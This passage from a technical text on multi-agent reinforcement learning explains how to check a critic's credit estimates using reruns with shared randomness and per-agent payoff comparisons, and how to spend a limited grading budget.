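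Like C3's replays, a rerun must also start from the right point. Chen and colleagues allow chance events missing from the record to be drawn again at random, but a new draw doesn't help if the first run changed a database that the designer cannot restore.

Chance can also hide an effect on $G$. Suppose it adds a standard deviation of 10 to $G$ in each run. If chance affects the two versions independently, about 800 pairs of runs are needed for an effect of 1 to be twice its standard error. If the same random numbers affect both versions equally, one pair is enough, which is why Moghaddasi's wildfire replays shared them. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) applies this old idea from simulation research to training language-model agents, and reports that sharing the randomness changes both the variance of the credit and the number of samples it requires.

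If the designer can record each agent's payoff separately, a second check can compare the predicted and measured effects on the others. Relative to the comparison action, B raises the agent's own payoff by 6 and lowers the others' by 5. The critic predicts the gain of 6 but no effect on the others, so its entire error is in the harm to others, which the total alone would not show. Neither check would find harm to victims outside $G$ or losses that come after the rerun ends.

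Over many cases, the comparison shows what share of the harm the estimate charges for. A critic that captures only half of the harm has the same effect as weighting the neighbours' payoffs by 1/2 in $G$, and at that weight the workshop agent takes the machine.

Reruns take a lot of work, so the designer has to choose which credits to test. Good candidates are actions that the critic has rarely seen and actions with high predicted credit, which training will make more common. In Ben-Gal and Tong's router data, with a budget that covered a quarter of the exact grading, a rule that directed the grading to where it would help most reduced the error of the removal estimates to 24% of the error under evenly spread grading.
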